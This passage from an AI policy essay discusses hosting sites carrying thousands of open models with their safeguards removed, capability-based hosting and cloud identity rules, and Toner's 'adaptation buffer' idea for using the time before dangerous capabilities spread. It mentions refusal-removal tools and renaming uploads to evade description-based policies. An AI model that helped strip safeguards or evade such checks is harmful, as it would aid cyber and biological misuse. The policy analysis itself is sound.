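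If only one laboratory pays for stronger protection, its competitors gain an advantage. A legal minimum for security would reduce that problem among American companies. The case for a minimum is strongest where a thief would gain most from early access.

### Hosting sites and rented computers

Once a developer has published a model, most people get it from a few large websites. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that in July Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. The site's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but the policy is harder to apply to a model without safeguards if its maker doesn't mention hacking.

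In early October Hugging Face took down one model that its maker had marketed for offensive hacking. Others with similar descriptions stayed up, and the company did not explain the difference. A policy based on descriptions is easy to evade, since the maker can upload the same file under a different name. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing models' refusals, argues that doing so merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Researchers and security professionals have lawful uses for such models.

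A rule based on capability would be harder to evade. A hosting site could refuse copies stripped of their safeguards if the original model had scored above a set level on cyber or biology tests, or limit them to users whose identity it had checked. This would inconvenience some researchers but not affect thousands of weaker models. The site would have to rely on published test results, because it couldn't evaluate every upload itself.

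Such a rule would mostly stop casual users. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering stripped models to everyone goes further. People can also move files to other sites or share them directly, as they did with Meta's leaked LLaMA. If Hugging Face became stricter, a site in another country could meet the remaining demand.

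Governments could also require third-party hosts to filter requests, keep records and ban abusers, as closed developers do. Because most users of large open-weight models rely on such hosts, this would restore some system-level safeguards for ordinary use. But it would also push people planning serious harm towards foreign hosts or private machines.

Running a large model privately usually means renting chips, so governments could make cloud companies check who their customers are. In January 2024 the US government proposed that cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those training large models, but the reporting rules never took effect. The November 2026 chip rule brings back some ownership checks for a different purpose. It concerns companies from particular countries, and its threshold of about 750 H100s is more than 20 times the 32 that Hyperstack used to run Kimi K3. An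 extortion gang renting one server would fall far below that threshold.

A threshold low enough to catch that gang would also cover many businesses and university groups, and an identity check wouldn't show what they were doing with the chips. The check could still help investigators after an attack, and might deter people who don't have a false identity ready. It wouldn't affect the use of models small enough to run on a laptop.

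### Using the time that remains

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued in 2025 against relying on attempts to keep dangerous AI capabilities from most people. At first, only a few companies can afford to build a model with a new capability, but many more organisations can do so as costs fall. A government trying to stop them all would have to monitor more companies and computers every year, and would eventually need very intrusive controls. Toner would instead use the time before a capability spreads to make society better able to withstand it.

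She calls this time an "adaptation buffer", which is much the same as the preparation window. Her approach deals with the international difficulty better than the other options do, because a hospital that has fixed a flaw in its software is safer from an attacker who tries to use it, whether the attacker's model was released in Beijing or Paris or was stolen. The approach also applies to capabilities that spread for reasons nobody foresaw.

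The June order contains some measures of this kind. It sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. According to Mondaq, it also tells federal officials to make security tools easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These organisations have few security staff and are unlikely to be in a programme like Glasswing. To find out whether the order has made them safer, the government would need to measure how many flaws they have fixed.

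The weak point in Toner's argument is that it depends on the window being long enough and on people using it. A four-month lag leaves little time even for software flaws that are quick to fix. The backlog in open-source projects suggests that funding maintainers would help more than another tool for finding flaws. Defenders outside the company also lose part of the window if a developer keeps a new capability secret, because they don't know to start preparing.

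In biology, defenders can shorten the work by preparing measures that don't depend on knowing the disease, such as stocks of good masks, cleaner indoor air and routine sewage monitoring for new pathogens. These would also help against natural epidemics, so governments have a reason to pay for them even if the sceptics are right about AI. But cleaning the air in a country's schools and hospitals would take years, far longer than any lag measured so far.

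Chip controls, staged releases and better security could give defenders more time. Toner's approach depends on some of these measures, at least for biology. Without her approach, the measures achieve little, because extra time protects users only if someone uses it to find and fix flaws.
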